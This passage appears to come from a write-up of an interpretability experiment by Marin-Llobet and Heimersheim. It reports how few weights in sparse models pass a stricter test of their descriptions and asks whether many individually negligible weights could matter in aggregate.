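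Even in the best model, about 85% of the nonzero weights fail the stricter test. In the sparse models, roughly a quarter of the weights with the largest effects pass. The descriptions of weights that pass cover only when they matter, not what they compute.

The experiment also gives some information about the tail when weights are ranked by effect instead of size. Deleting a single weight changed the error by between less than 0.000001 and more than 0.001, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim say that weights at the bottom of this range contribute essentially nothing. That holds for each weight on its own, but if the effects of 10,000 such weights simply added up, they could change the error by nearly 0.01, more than most single weights in the sample. Testing this would require deleting them together.
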